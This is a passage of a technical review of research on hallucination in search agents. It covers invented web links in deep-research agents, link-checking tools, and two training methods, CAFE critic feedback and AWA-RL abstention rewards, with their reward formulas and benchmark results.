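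The 25 questions with no answer show the same tradeoff as other abstention tests. Gemini's agent correctly rejected none of them, OpenAI's rejected 28%, and Salesforce's rejected 80%. But Salesforce's agent answered none of the 25 comparable questions with answers correctly, while OpenAI's got 28% right. These figures count a response as correct if the agent got it right in either of two runs.

### Invented links

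Rao and colleagues found that two deep research agents together invented web addresses more than twice as often as eight models with ordinary search. But Google's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' addresses, so the combined figure mostly reflects that agent and may not show that deep research in general increases hallucination.

Google's deep research agent invented web addresses at a higher rate than its model with ordinary search, while OpenAI's agent did so at a lower rate. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro invented 4.8% of its addresses with ordinary search and 13.3% as a deep research agent. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, compared with 5.4% to 8.8% for the company's four models with ordinary search. Rao and colleagues suggest that Google's agent may combine parts of several retrieved addresses into a plausible new one, and that OpenAI's may cite only pages it has visited. They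 couldn't check either explanation because the companies don't publish those details.

Longer reports also contain more invented links. Multiplying each rate by the number of links per answer gives about 15 invented links per answer for Google's agent and 1.4 for OpenAI's, compared with about 0.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary search and 0.2 to 0.4 for OpenAI's ordinary search models. OpenAI's agent has a lower error rate but still gives more invented links per answer.

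The method also counts a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine never saved the page, so some of these links may once have worked.

Extra rounds worked well when the model used them to check its links. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether a link works and let them replace any that didn't. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A separate breakdown in the paper lists 0.4% to 1.8% of the final links as probably invented, which doesn't quite fit those totals, but both sets of figures are low.

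The tool helped a small model, GPT-5 nano, much less. The model often proposed addresses that had already failed, and 7.5% of its final links were dead. A working link can also lead to a page that doesn't support the claim, so checking links solves only part of the citation problem.

### Training an agent to correct its search

Training can reduce unsupported answers by improving how an agent searches. In *CAFE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the agent can pause during a search and request feedback. The same model then acts as a critic, reading the search so far and suggesting what to do next.

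The training has three stages:

1. A larger model finds the first mistake in each failed search, inserts a request for feedback, and writes the feedback and a corrected continuation. The agent learns from the repaired searches that reach the right answer.
2. Reinforcement learning teaches the agent when to request feedback and how to use it.
3. The critic learns to prefer feedback from a successful search over feedback from a failed search with a similar history.

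Liu and colleagues repeat the last two stages because the agent's mistakes change as it improves.

In the second stage, the model attempts each question several times. Let u be the success rate of attempts that request feedback minus the success rate of those that don't. If three of four attempts with feedback succeed and one of four without it does, u = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The reward for an attempt is

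r + β·C·u − κ·max(n − 1, 0)

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, C is 1 if the agent requested feedback and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of requests. The constants β and κ control the size of the bonus and the penalty for repeated requests. The method also gives less credit to the steps before a useful request than to those after it, since the earlier steps may have caused the problem.

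Liu and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it contains at least one factual claim that the retrieved evidence doesn't support. They averaged the results over seven test sets:

| Qwen2.5-7B agent | Hallucinated answers | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| No search training | 29.9% | 38.1% |
| Trained with rewards for correct answers | 17.6% | 49.7% |
| CAFE | 12.6% | 52.5% |

Ordinary search training accounts for 12.3 points of the 17.3-point total reduction, and CAFE adds the other 5.0. CAFE's largest improvements over ordinary training were 10.8 points on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and 9.4 on MuSiQue.

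This is good evidence that training can make answers better supported. However, the measure counts a correct answer from memory as a hallucination if the search didn't find support for it, and doesn't count a false answer as one if a retrieved page supports it. The test questions also have answers, so the agent may have improved by finding the needed evidence more often. This doesn't show that it would abstain when no such evidence exists.

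### Rewarding abstention

The usual reward treats an abstention like a wrong answer, so an agent never does worse by guessing. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) changes this with abstention-aware reinforcement learning (AWA-RL). A correct answer still earns 1 and a wrong one 0, but abstaining earns a reward that depends on the question.

They first run an agent trained without an abstention reward on each training question and estimate its probability p of answering correctly. The starting reward for abstaining is

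1 − max(p, 0.05)^γ

where γ, the "courage" setting, is between 0 and 1. A lower value makes abstaining less attractive. Suppose the agent gets a question right 30% of the time, so answering earns 0.30 on average:

| Courage setting γ | Reward for abstaining when p = 0.30 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 | Abstain |
| 0.2 | 1 − 0.30^0.2 ≈ 0.21 | Answer |

The break-even probability is 50% when γ is 1 and about 25% when γ is 0.2. During training, the system also compares how often the agent abstains with how often these estimates imply it should. It lowers the reward if the agent abstains too often, down to −1 if it always abstains, and raises the reward if the agent abstains too rarely, up to 1 if it never abstains.

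Zhang and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. The model had first learned to search from examples written by a larger model.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.25 | 50.9% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
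| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

With γ at 0.2, the agent's accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points, but its rate of wrong answers fell by 15.7 points. Precision, the share of attempted answers that were right, rose from 55.9% to 66.2%. With γ at 0.25, the agent gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the agent with a fixed reward, so adjusting the reward to the question seems useful.

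A fixed reward for abstaining was much riskier when the model hadn't first learned to search from examples. Even a reward of 0.05 made it abstain on 99.9% of questions and answer none correctly. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to abstaining being much easier than learning to search. Adding unanswerable questions to the training data was also unreliable. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, the model that hadn't learned from examples abstained on 52.2% of the test questions, compared with only 1.8% for the model that had.

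AWA-RL's test questions all have answers, so these results show that an agent can learn to skip questions it would probably get wrong, but not whether it can recognize that a fact is missing after several searches return related text. A developer could test this by running the trained agent on DeclineCraft with one search and then with several. If the agent still abstained correctly less often with several searches, the training would not have fixed the problem that Thakur and colleagues found.
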